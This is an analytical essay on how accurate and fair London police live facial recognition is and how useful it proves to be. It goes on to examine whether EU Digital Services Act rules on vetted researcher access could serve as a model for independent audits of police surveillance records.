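How accurate live facial recognition sounds depends on whether false alerts are measured as a share of faces scanned or of all alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent of faces scanned in the year to September 2025. The South East Londoner, a local news site, divides by alerts instead and gets 0.56 percent for 2025, down from 87.5 percent in 2020. By either measure, the system now produces few known false alerts.

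A true alert means only that the system recognized someone on the watchlist. In Tooting on March 26, the police confirmed all 15 alerts as true but made only two arrests and took no action in 12 cases. Big Brother Watch (2025), a privacy group, objects that most people the system flagged in the year to September 2025 weren't wanted for arrest. Police may have had other reasons to look for them, such as checking that they were obeying court conditions, but the table doesn't list these reasons separately.

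Some rows also contain errors. For Streatham on July 13, the police list six alerts, but count only four as true and none as false. For King's Cross on May 16, they list three alerts and three arrests but no true alerts. These are probably typing mistakes, but an outsider can't correct them without the underlying records.

### Were the false alerts biased?

The 2026 table has no column for ethnicity, but the Met's annual report includes some information on it. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police stopped six of the ten and arrested none. The Met said the imbalance wasn't statistically significant because the sample was small.

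Ten false alerts is a small sample, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If a quarter were, the chance that eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people is only about 1 in 2,400. If half were, it is about 1 in 18. The Met's claim is therefore reasonable only if nearly half the crowd was Black. The South East Londoner reports that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger Black population than the London average. But that average is only about 14 percent, so a crowd that was nearly half Black seems unlikely.

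This still wouldn't prove that the algorithm is worse at recognizing Black faces. If a large share of the people on the watchlist are Black, there are more similar faces that the software could confuse with a Black passerby's. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need the racial makeup of the crowd and the watchlist, and preferably the software's score for each false alert.

### The people the cameras missed

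The Met can count the people its system flagged but not those on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes a test that can count these misses. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras in London among the public. The testers had photographs of every volunteer, so they knew when the software should have found a match.

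The laboratory later ran the saved video through a different company's system, Corsight Apollo 4. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a setting that some police have used, the system missed the volunteers 11 percent of the time. If the Met's NEC system missed the same share, about 290 people on its watchlist would have walked past unnoticed during those eight months. That is only a rough guess, since the products differ and the volunteers weren't trying to avoid the cameras.

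The test also provides a fairer comparison between groups, because the volunteers had stated their own ethnicity. The recognition rate ranged from 86 percent for white men to 94 percent for Black men, a difference that could have arisen by chance. When the software was set to accept weaker matches, false matches differed significantly between groups, and the laboratory judged the system "not equitable".

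At the stricter setting, the laboratory called the system equitable because it found no significant difference in false matches. But only three volunteers triggered a false match, even with a watchlist ten times the usual size, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

The National Physical Laboratory could test the new product without recruiting more volunteers because the earlier ones had agreed to further use of their images. Police could keep a similar collection for each kind of tool and repeat the test whenever a vendor changes its software.

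### An accurate tool may not be a useful one

British Transport Police, who cover the railways, spent £320,000 on a trial of live facial recognition that scanned more than 500,000 faces. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the system made one false match and that no arrests resulted directly from the trial. The trial did very well if judged only by its false match rate.

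In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police put live facial recognition cameras on fixed mounts for six months and arrested more than 170 people. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras found wanted people, but the fall is weak evidence that they reduced crime, because crime might have fallen anyway. A researcher would want to compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras, and to check whether crime had moved to nearby streets.

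The officer time that deployments take is also hard to judge. Officers who stand beside a camera for five hours could have been looking for wanted people in other ways. The Metropolitan Police refused to say how many officers attended each deployment, arguing that disclosing the numbers would help criminals, but the force could probably publish a yearly total of officer hours without that risk.

Even complete totals of alerts and arrests also show little about how officers treat a match, including whether they misunderstand it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian story, describes a November 2026 report by Britain's police inspectors on searches that officers run after an event, using an image from a camera or phone. The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not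 evidence, and that in a few cases officers relied on it too heavily. They also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### How vetted access works for online platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but not from the police.

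The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides who gets access. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study serious risks to society, such as threats to elections, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

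If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if releasing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides.

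Platforms are supposed to remove or disguise personal details unless this would make the research impossible. Zaccour and colleagues consider the act a possible model for public agencies because it requires platforms to justify restrictions and doesn't let them refuse access only to protect their commercial interests. They also warn that regulators still haven't explained how to anonymize data while keeping it usable for an audit.

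The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on October 29, 2025, so researchers have had only about a year to apply, get the data and publish. In December 2025, the European Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for several violations. One was obstructing researchers who wanted data already public on the platform, which a simpler part of Article 40 covers. If a company resists sharing public posts, police departments and vendors may well resist sharing case files, so a similar law for the police would need real penalties.

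### What would carry over to the police

The secure facility would be the easiest model to adapt to surveillance logs. The US Census Bureau and other federal agencies already let approved researchers study confidential records in secure data centers, where staff check results before researchers can take them out. In a similar center, a researcher could connect a face search to its candidate list and case file without making any of them public. The center could also combine records from many departments to give researchers the larger samples they need. The redaction that protects people in a public log would be mostly unnecessary there, although staff should still remove names that a study doesn't need.

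Collecting so many case files in one place would tempt hackers and perhaps other government agencies. Researchers could instead send their calculations to each police department and leave the records there. Zaccour and colleagues describe an audit of online recommendation systems that worked this way, in which the companies returned totals with random noise added. Leaving the records with the departments would be safer, but it depends on them cooperating and keeping their records in the same format.

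Whoever controls researchers' access should be independent of both the police and the vendor. In Rochester, the department that provided the footage also set the limits on disclosure. A state auditor might be a better choice than an attorney general, whose office often works with the police on prosecutions. The auditor would need the power to demand records from vendors as well as the police, including records of which software version made each match.

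Some police files concern open investigations, so police would need one ground for refusing access that online platforms don't have. Delaying access would usually be enough, though.

One of the grounds in the EU's law, that the organization doesn't have the data, would be a bigger problem because many police departments could truthfully cite it. They never recorded whether a match was right. Lawmakers would have to require officers to record the outcome of each match, including "unknown". They would also have to pay for regular tests, like the one with London's volunteers, to find out what the tool misses.

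Freedom to publish may be the hardest part to secure. A police department could reasonably ask for a fixed period to check a draft for names and details of open cases, but it shouldn't be able to stop researchers from publishing a conclusion that embarrasses it. They also need protection from lawsuits. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that ended a study of Instagram under pressure from Meta.

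A law would also have to define who counts as a researcher. Washington's research exception probably leaves out reporters and campaign groups, and the EU's requirement to belong to a research organization would exclude many reporters. A newspaper could work with a university, as some already do, but it would need a university willing to challenge the police.
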